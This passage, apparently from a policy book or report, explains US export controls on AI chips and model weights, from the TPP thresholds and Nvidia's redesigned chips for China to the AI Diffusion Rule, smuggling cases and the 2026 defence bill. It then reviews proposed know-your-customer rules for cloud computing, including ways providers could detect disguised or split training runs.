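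A licence gives weaker control than Shevlane's cloud access, because BIS makes only one decision, before the chip leaves. Afterwards, BIS can refuse the next shipment or penalise the seller, but the buyer keeps the chip. BIS therefore relies mainly on checking in advance how powerful the chip is and who is buying it.

### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's power by its *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

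TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 1,979 × 8 gives the same score. Without the multiplication by bit length, a chip would look twice as powerful whenever its maker quoted the speed for shorter numbers. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest counts, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security.

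The H200, a later Nvidia chip, combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. It is better at many jobs, but *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre equipment installer Introl, gives it the same TPP as the H100, 15,832. TPP does not measure memory or the connections between chips. A processor sits idle if its memory cannot supply data fast enough, and a training run on thousands of chips slows down if they cannot exchange results quickly.

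### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

The first controls, in October 2022, applied only to exports to China and Macau. A chip needed a licence if it reached both a processing speed equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and an *interconnect* speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100.

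These sales were legal, but CSET reports that BIS concluded such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it.

BIS also lowered the TPP threshold for some chips to 1,600. CSET suggests that officials were worried about Chinese companies buying weaker chips in larger numbers. The lower threshold alone would have covered many gaming chips and obsolete data-centre chips, so BIS added a test of *performance density*, TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The H100's processor has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. Newer manufacturing methods fit more calculations into each square millimetre and usually use less electricity per calculation, so density separates modern chips from old ones. To reduce a chip's density,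 a designer has to make the chip slower or enlarge it without making it faster, and larger chips cost more to produce.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence, usually refused |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| Data centre | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Application to BIS at least 25 days before shipping |
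| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Application to BIS at least 25 days before shipping |
| Other, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | Any | Application to BIS at least 25 days before shipping |

A manufacturer cannot avoid the thresholds by putting several small chips on one circuit board, because BIS adds up their scores. But the thresholds apply to each product, not to a customer's whole purchase, so a company could still fill a building with chips that each fall below them.

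The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a *D:5 country*, which is BIS's label for a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. BIS was worried that Chinese companies would set up data centres abroad and continue training there. CSET says BIS had never before taken account of where a buyer had its headquarters.

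In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse a licence to sell H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, but would probably approve the same sale to a Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, which is French. It would review a sale to a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, case by case. The outcomes can differ even when the chip and the declared purpose are the same. BIS cannot tell from an order whether the buyer will train a translator or a targeting system, so it uses nationality as a rough guide.

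Most of the licence requirements extended to 43 more countries, largely in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because dealers there might resell the chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for buyers in the countries outside group D:5, unless the buyer belonged to a company from a D:5 country.

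### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia responded to the new thresholds with another chip for China, the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both scores are just low enough to avoid a licence. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so it is good at running trained models, a job that often depends more on memory than on processing speed.

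In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Neither the H20's design nor the published thresholds changed during these months.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. A January 2026 rule moved applications for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set upper limits on TPP and, this time, also on memory speed.

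| Chip | TPP | Memory speed, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| *Limit for case-by-case review* | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 |

The limits are just above the performance of AMD's MI325X and well below that of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200. In nine months the government had gone from blocking a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to considering sales of one with a TPP nearly seven times as high. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

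Sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the volume exported may not exceed 50% of US shipments. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance and security. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including checks on its own customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also mentions safeguards on remote access to the chips over a network.

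The last two conditions are meant to regulate what happens after the sale, but BIS has to trust a buyer in China to screen customers and keep accurate records. If the buyer breaks its promises, BIS can only refuse further licences.

By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences and told investors not to expect any revenue from China, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

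### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that would have required export licences for both advanced chips and model weights. The chip requirement covered every country, with exceptions for different groups of countries.

The first group was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without applying for a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. The existing near-ban continued for the D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country, including Switzerland and India, was in a middle group that could buy chips up to a limit.

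BIS set the limit at a TPP of 790 million per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. This is simply the sum of the individual chips' scores, so it would allow about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval until a country reached its limit and then refuse further applications. It could double the limit for a government that promised to protect the chips. BIS planned to track each country's total using the purchase orders that exporters submitted with their applications. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a public table for the running totals.

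A buyer outside the D:5 countries, and not owned by a company from one, could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if the buyer and seller filed the right notices. Large data-centre companies could apply for validated status, which gave them a separate allowance in return for strict security. One such company could have installed a TPP of 633 million in a single middle-group country in early 2025, rising to about 5 billion, or roughly 320,000 H100s, in 2027. BIS chose these allowances to keep each company's clusters about a year behind the size BIS thought the most advanced models would need.

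The rule treated a model as advanced if its training took 10²⁶ operations or more, about 100 times as many as the main stage of Olmo 3's training. If H100s reach 40% of their top speed during training, the 1,700 in the small-order allowance would need nearly five years for such a run. The 50,000 in a country's allocation could finish it in about two months if one developer could use and connect them all. The small-order allowance would therefore have kept a buyer well away from the frontier. The country limit would have done so only if the leading models had moved far beyond 10²⁶ operations by the time a country had bought its chips, as BIS expected.

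### Licensing the weights

The same rule created a new entry on BIS's control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes this as the first export control on model weights. BIS based the threshold on the number of operations because, for a given design, a model that takes more computing to train generally performs better. It did not control smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered their own.

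BIS set a quota for chips but not for weights, because a thief needs only one copy. It planned instead to presume denial for every application to export weights outside the first group of countries. Companies based in that group could also keep weights in most other countries, but only if they met security requirements.

Under the control, BIS also claimed authority over the weights of models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US rules. Most large developers used such chips, so BIS could use its control over hardware to regulate the models trained on it.

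BIS placed no new restrictions on applications and APIs, so users everywhere could still send requests to the models. It wrote that it wanted to preserve global access "through structured mechanisms" such as these. This came close to making Shevlane's recommendation law, because foreign customers could use a model while its weights stayed in a secure building. The rule put far fewer limits on how customers used the model, and left those decisions to the developer.

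The exemption for open weights is harder to reconcile with the rest of the rule. A closed model above the threshold needed a licence, but anyone could publish the weights of a model above the same threshold without one. This follows from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) usual practice of not controlling published material, but BIS also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model that had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could test open models for dangers, and small companies could adapt them for jobs that large developers neglected, such as translation. BIS promised to monitor the risks and reserved the option of acting later.

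Customers could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. BIS allowed at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training, which is far more than an ordinary fine-tuning job on a service such as Tinker would need.

The exemption also covered some closed models. Once somebody published a model's weights, BIS would no longer require a licence for less capable closed models, even those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A hostile government would have no reason to steal a weak closed model if it could download a stronger one. This is sensible, but open developers would have determined how long the control on each closed model lasted. If Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap between open and closed models held, a new closed model would have needed a licence for only about four months. The control could have given defenders a head start, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing was meant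 to, but it could not have kept a given level of ability out of other countries for long.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. Some American technology companies had also opposed it, while others had supported it.

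BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026, along with the entry for model weights. At the same time, it expanded its controls on chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of resale. Recipients owned by American companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The new rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

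The government can still use export controls against a particular model, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But that order applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks. It also restricted use of the models through a service, which the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. There is now no general rule on which weights developers may store abroad.

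### Smuggling and China's supply

The redesigned chips show that the controls changed what companies sold openly. It is much harder to find out how many controlled chips reached China anyway. BIS cited reports in 2025 that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. Others smuggled them. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, a US court unsealed a case involving $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. In March 2026 prosecutors brought a case involving $2.5 billion of equipment.

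At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. Together they would have a TPP of about 84 million, or a tenth of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about a year and a half to complete 10²⁶ operations. One smuggling network of this size could therefore supply a serious research group, but not a leading developer. Several such networks, or one on the scale of the March case, could make a real difference to a large company.

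Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of smuggling succeeds. More prosecutions might mean that smuggling has increased or that enforcement has improved. Chips are also small enough to hide in ordinary freight and valuable enough to be worth smuggling, although the data centres that use them are conspicuous.

China's computing capacity is uncertain for the same reason. Its companies use chips bought before the controls, weaker chips bought legally afterwards, smuggled chips, chips from Chinese manufacturers and chips rented in other countries. A count that left out any of these could be badly wrong. A larger total would not prove that the controls had failed, because China might have built even more if Nvidia had been free to sell there, and nobody can observe how much more.

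Chinese companies have used foreign subsidiaries and foreign data centres, which suggests that they could not get enough good chips at home at a reasonable price. This is some evidence that the export controls had an effect, but it does not show how large the effect was, because some of the companies may have wanted data centres near foreign customers.

The timing of a control also affects how much it can achieve. One commenter on the October 2022 rule asked BIS for more notice of such controls. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts. Buyers keep the chips they bought before a control began, so its effect grows as those chips wear out or become obsolete, and depends on the government keeping the rules in place for years. The reversals over the H20 and the H200 gave buyers several chances to stock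 up, although Chinese officials did not always want them to.

### Lost sales and Chinese chipmakers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues for controlling chips mainly because a country needs thousands of them to train an advanced model and cannot copy them. It believes the Chinese government wants advanced AI to improve its weapons, military planning and surveillance. Even if some chips get through, a control can still help if it forces the buyer to pay more, wait longer or use less efficient chips. BIS noted that outsiders can often find or reconstruct a model's design and supporting code, which makes chips and finished weights better targets for controls. The rebuilding of AlphaFold 3 supports that judgement.

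Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* in The Korea Times. A company that loses sales has less money for research, and its Chinese competitors gain the customers. Programmers who learn to write software for Chinese chips may also keep using them even if American ones return. Kessler's reference to the "American technology ecosystem" reflects the same concern.

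In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods the rule excluded. BIS said it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage, but it narrowed the controls only in places. In 2023, CSET expected Chinese companies to feel more pressure to find domestic alternatives, and called the effect on China's military development "an open question".

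Whether the controls are worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly Chinese manufacturers improve. If they can soon make comparable chips in large numbers, the United States will have given up revenue for a short delay and strengthened its competitors. If they can't, each year of controls leaves China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. China had reasons to build its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls cannot account for all the progress it makes. But the controls give its manufacturers a protected market, since customers who cannot buy the best American chips have to consider local ones.

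For this reason the United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines. Supplying the machines while refusing to sell chips would help China make its own replacements. Restricting the machines would also achieve less if Nvidia could sell China as many finished chips as it liked. In May 2025 BIS also warned companies around the world that using certain advanced Chinese chips might break US export rules. The warning could reduce foreign demand for those chips, but it is unlikely to deter buyers in China, whose government wants them to use domestic products.

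Complying with the controls also costs money. One commenter on the 2022 rule said few people understood it, so small firms might break it by accident or stop legitimate exports to be safe. BIS disagreed, but simplified parts of the rule. The thresholds have since changed several times, and a seller now has to consider the chip, the country, the buyer's parent company and sometimes the buyer's own customers.

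### The December 2026 defence bill

Congress may soon put some of these controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to relax. Three bills on chips are attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. Congress has passed this act every year for more than half a century, so members often attach bills to it that might not pass alone.

The *AI Overwatch Act* would ban sales of Blackwell-quality chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the ban would turn his current position into law. As Eastland describes the bill, the ban would begin one generation above the H200, so it would apparently leave BIS free to consider H200 licences case by case. The bill would also give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and it includes provisions on Chinese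 companies' use of foreign data centres.

The *Match Act* covers chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies that have equipment makers, such as the Netherlands (ASML) and Japan (Tokyo Electron). The administration would then have to apply US controls to those companies directly. ASML could lose a lot, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines they had already sold, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so a government that can withhold it has some influence over equipment already in China. The third bill, the *Chip Security Act*, would require a way to track exported chips.

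The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version contained the three chip bills. Support for them grew in November amid concern about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible breaches of US export controls. The White House contributed the provisions on foreign data centres but had not endorsed the bills.

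On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final text. Eastland reported that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the negotiators needed. As of 4 December the negotiators had not published the text, and both chambers still had to pass it before Trump could sign it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a related measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers could.

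## Know-your-customer checks for cloud computing

Renting chips from a cloud company is the way of getting computing power that is most like using a model through an interface such as GPT-3's. The company keeps the chip in its own building, and the customer logs in over the internet, runs software on it and pays by the hour. If the customer breaks the contract, the company can close the account and rent the chip to somebody else, whereas an exporter loses control of a chip on delivery.

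A cloud company knows much less about its customers' work than a model provider. OpenAI could read what GPT-3's users typed, and Thinking Machines receives every training example Tinker customers send. A company that rents out bare machines usually promises not to look at what customers run on them, so it has to judge customers by who they are and how much computing they use. *Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules would require it to verify customers' identities and look more closely at the heaviest users.

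### A scheme borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such rules for the United States. At the time, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 chip could still rent one from an American cloud provider. A bill in Congress would have banned this for customers in China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because it would cost American providers business and give China more reason to develop its own computing industry. An exporter who sells a few chips at a time cannot stop the buyer from combining them into a cluster, but a cloud provider can monitor a customer's use as it grows and cut off access.

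The proposed checks for cloud computing are modeled on those in banking. American banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns a company that opens an account, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. For more than a decade regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and most banks neglected them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion of the rules. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke large sums into smaller ones. This practice, called *structuring*, is now a crime in itself.

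Banking also shows how expensive such checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect their own scheme to cost far less because it would apply to very few customers.

### The threshold and why it must move

Under the proposal, a provider would carry out full checks only on customers whose projects exceeded a set number of operations. It could estimate that number from its bills, without seeing any of the customer's data. At top speed an H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so an hour's rent buys at most

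989.5 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A project of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. The actual cost would be higher because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data.

Egan and Heim suggested requiring checks starting at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that level in 2023, and their developers could afford to comply.

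A customer may keep adding chips, so the provider will not always know the total in advance. Egan and Heim therefore recommended warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing than a leading developer or about as much. An order for thousands of chips also usually involves negotiations with the provider's sales staff, who would notice it anyway. The total is only a rough guide to the size of the final training run, because a project that includes earlier experiments and revisions can use two to four times as much computing as the run itself.

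A fixed threshold would soon be out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the amount needed falls to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take the following amount after *t* years:

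10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

After four years this is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, close to the compute used in the main training stage of Olmo 3. A regulator that lowered the threshold at the same rate would eventually be checking academic laboratories and small companies, but if it kept the threshold fixed, it would miss models as capable as those it originally wanted to monitor.

Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. They would lower it as training became more efficient, but might raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a more systematic method: regulators would give new models a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less computing. The paper also gives the threshold a stronger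 purpose than Egan and Heim did, since its plan would let governments halt large training runs around the world. Customer checks introduced for monitoring could later help enforce such a halt.

### Records, reports and the government's part

A company above the threshold would have to prove that it was legally registered and name its directors and board members. It would also have to give the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and *beneficial owners*, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and record whether it granted access.

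The provider would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggested several possible warning signs:

- the customer is under sanctions or on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions;
- its owners, directors or internet addresses have strong links to a country of concern;
- it sends large amounts of data to such a country or receives large amounts from it;
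- nobody can tell where its money comes from;
- it asks for much more computing than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

The last of these is unrelated to nationality, so it could alert the government to an unusually ambitious project by an American company, which an export licence would not do.

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a new unit in the Commerce Department would design the scheme with the industry, investigate violations and impose fines. It could order a provider to suspend a customer, and whistleblowers might receive rewards, as they do in banking. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to require providers to get a licence before supplying computing above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List. In the longer term, they hoped an international body would align countries' rules, because customers who disliked American checks could otherwise move to providers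 elsewhere.

They conceded that the scheme would miss small specialised models, including some that could help develop chemical weapons. A lower threshold would catch more of these but produce too many reports to be useful. Providers would struggle to verify customers' stated plans, and owners could hide behind shell companies. The cloud companies would also know far more about the technology than the officials supervising them, at least at first.

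### The American rule of January 2024

The US government soon proposed its own version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered *infrastructure as a service*, rented computing on which customers run their own software. It would require providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models.

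The identity checks were mainly a response to hacking. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. The rule therefore applied to far more than AI chips. It covered free trials, proxy services and networks that deliver web pages, and set no minimum amount of computing.

Providers would collect every new customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses, but would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The proposal left out national identity numbers because checking them would have been too burdensome. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to make the same checks. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a provider would have 30 days to drop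 a reseller that it knew had failed to correct problems.

A provider would also have to report any transaction with a foreigner that "results or could result in" the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run's existence. The Commerce Department would set the technical conditions that define these models, such as the amount of computing, and update those conditions as the technology changed.

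President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the training reports in October 2023. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. The rule was therefore narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme, since an American company could have trained a model of any size without appearing in a report. The rule also exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, although a Chinese customer could rent from them too.

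The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure included the main cloud providers, and the higher one added every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably did not resell cloud services. Checking a new foreign customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. The bureau assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, which seems low for the largest providers.

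### What the industry said, and what became of the rule

The government had asked for comments on identity checks in 2021. Most respondents warned that the checks would burden providers, and some doubted that they would work, because skilled hackers could evade them. Others predicted that the government's power to restrict particular customers or countries would drive business to foreign cloud companies.

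The training reports posed a further difficulty because providers themselves would have to decide whether a customer might be training a model of the relevant kind, as noted in Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. i2Coalition, a trade group for internet companies, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able to rely on certificates from their customers. This would protect privacy and spare providers from guessing, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false certificate. The proposed rule treated deliberately ignoring the facts as knowing them, so a provider that accepted a doubtful statement from someone renting thousands of linked chips might still have broken the rule.

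CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended proceeding only with the identity checks for the time being. It also asked the government to clarify its goals for monitoring AI. This was sensible advice, since providers already collected much of the identity information, but nobody had shown how to recognise a dangerous training run.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, according to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. This removed the president's instruction to require training reports, but the main identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order. A public database of AI laws still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as a proposal in March 2025, and the department apparently never finalized it.

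National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded in 2025 that once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone, no American export control would restrict renting computing power. WilmerHale reports that a November 2026 export rule now restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

### What a provider can see

Seferis and Fist list the information that a cloud company can collect without reading its customers' files.

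| Measurement | Do providers already have it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for reservations and billing | The most computing the job could have used |
| Traffic between machines | Yes, for monitoring equipment | Whether the chips are working together on one task |
| Data entering and leaving | Yes, for monitoring equipment | Whether the job is answering outside users or exchanging data with another site |
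| Electricity use | Yes, for monitoring equipment | How hard the machines are working |
| Activity of processor cores and memory | Some do | More detailed clues to the type of calculation |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the customer is actually training |

All the rows except the last describe how much work a customer is doing and how that work is divided among machines, but not its purpose. A translation model and a model that finds tanks could produce the same chip-hours, traffic and electricity bill. The provider also cannot tell from these measurements what the finished model can do, and even the developer may not know until it has tested the model.

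A provider can check whether a customer's description of its work is plausible without opening the customer's files. A company that says it is running a finished chatbot should receive steady requests from outside users. If its machines instead exchange huge amounts of data with each other and almost none with the outside world, it is probably training a model, and the provider could ask about it.

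Some cloud companies offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware hides a customer's data even from the provider. Similar technology might one day let a chip confirm particular facts about a training run while keeping the code and data secret. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years. Until then, a provider that wanted to know what a dataset contains would have to trust the customer's description or break its promise of privacy.

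### Telling training from other work

Seferis and Fist propose a simple rule for recognising training jobs. The provider asks the customer what the job is and accepts the answer if it is training. Otherwise, the provider compares the job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reaches all three counts as training, one that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training", and one that reaches none counts as neither.

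They suggest 10²⁴ operations as the limit for the total, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required developers to report a model. The limit on operations per second should be low enough that nobody below it could train a leading model in less than three or four years. For a model of 10²⁶ operations and a period of three years, that works out at

10²⁶ ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

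About 1,070 H100s running at top speed could reach this limit. Olmo 3's main training stage used up to 1,024 H100s, just below it. But its total of nearly a million chip-hours corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations at top speed, so the rule would still have flagged it as potential training.

A customer could try to disguise training, for example by adding fake internet traffic to imitate a chatbot. Seferis and Fist point out that such tricks add activity without removing the calculations that training requires. The disguised job would still exceed the limits. This is a good argument that the rule would miss few large training runs, but it does not show that the jobs it flags are training, since a large weather simulation might also need many chips and fast connections.

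Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs. They think the extra false alarms would be tolerable because so few companies can afford to train a leading model. At the suggested limit, however, a customer would attract attention after about 281,000 H100-hours. At $2 per hour, that comes to about $560,000, which far more organisations can afford than can afford to train a leading model.

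Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms if hidden training runs were rare. Suppose providers handled 10,000 jobs of this size in a year, and 20 of them belonged to a concealed project. A test that was right 99% of the time would catch nearly all of the 20, but would also flag about 100 innocent jobs. Investigators could manage 120 cases, but not if each one meant a long dispute about confidential data.

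Nobody yet knows whether the proposed rule would come close to that accuracy. Seferis and Fist base their case on assumptions about how training works and did not test the rule on real jobs. Other researchers have tried to classify jobs using records that cloud operators released, but Seferis and Fist warn that these records do not represent the training of leading models. A convincing test would need data from large AI clusters, including data on jobs that their owners were trying to hide.

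### Splitting the work

A customer could also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing one training run into smaller jobs, as some people divide bank deposits to avoid reports. It might train a model for a week with one provider, save the weights and continue with another. Forty jobs of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations would together reach a threshold of 10²⁶, but each would be far below it.

Seferis and Fist would catch a split training run by adding up the customer's suspicious jobs. The low limit of 10²⁴ is meant to ensure that each piece counts as suspicious. For jobs that run at the same time, the provider would also measure how much data they exchange, because the parts of an ordinary training run must keep sharing their adjustments to the weights. Customers could escape only by using pieces so small and slow that the model would be obsolete before training finished, or by finding a way to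 train with almost no communication between sites.

This works across several providers only if they share their records with each other or with a central body. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can support the largest training runs, which would make sharing practical. The providers could replace customers' names with code numbers, but they would still need to know when two accounts belonged to the same customer. A determined evader would open the accounts through separate shell companies, so the calculation depends on the identity checks to find the common owner.

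Egan and Heim noted that American competition law might restrict rival providers from sharing customer information. They hoped the authorities would allow it, as they had for information about cyberattacks, and suggested methods that let companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

### Privacy and customers who own their chips

Egan and Heim's scheme would keep training data private, but a developer would have to disclose its directors' home addresses and describe its plans, and the government might learn of a project before the public did. These disclosures are easier to justify for a few companies spending tens of millions of dollars than for everyone who rents a server. The 2024 proposal did less to limit the intrusion, since it required providers to collect personal details even from customers on a free trial.

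A company that owns its chips can avoid the checks because it doesn't need a cloud provider. This is a serious gap, since some of the largest developers, including Google, train models in their own data centres. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies should monitor their own use and keep the same records, but thought the government would probably need new legal authority to require it. A company also has less reason to be candid about itself than a cloud provider has to be candid about a customer. KYC rules work best for customers who need a large cluster for a few months and cannot afford to build one.

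### More power for the cloud companies

The scheme would give a small number of companies more influence over who can develop advanced AI, and several of them develop it themselves. Google, for example, sells its own Gemini models and rents chips to other developers. Under KYC rules, Google would receive a description of a competitor's project and could delay access while it asked for more documents. Microsoft, another large cloud provider, has publicly called for KYC checks. It may well be right about the risks, but large companies can also afford new rules more easily than small ones.

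Sharing information between providers would make this problem worse. If one provider wrongly identifies a customer as dangerous and warns the others, the customer may be unable to rent a large cluster anywhere. The same warnings help stop customers who really are dangerous, because one provider's refusal achieves little if the next accepts the business. As with the vetting programmes for models, a rejected customer would need an independent body to appeal to.

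Public computing programmes give some researchers an alternative. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 non-governmental partners, including technology companies. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply by describing their project, and successful applicants receive computing time or other resources. Projects on making AI safe, secure and trustworthy had priority in the first call, and the first 35 projects received awards that May.

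The people who award such grants know much more about the purpose of the work than a cloud company, because applicants must explain it before they receive any computing time. They can also choose projects for their public value, even when the applicant could never pay the market price. But reading proposals takes time. The awards also suit academic studies better than the training of a leading model, so they would be little help to a company that commercial providers had turned away.

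## The 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

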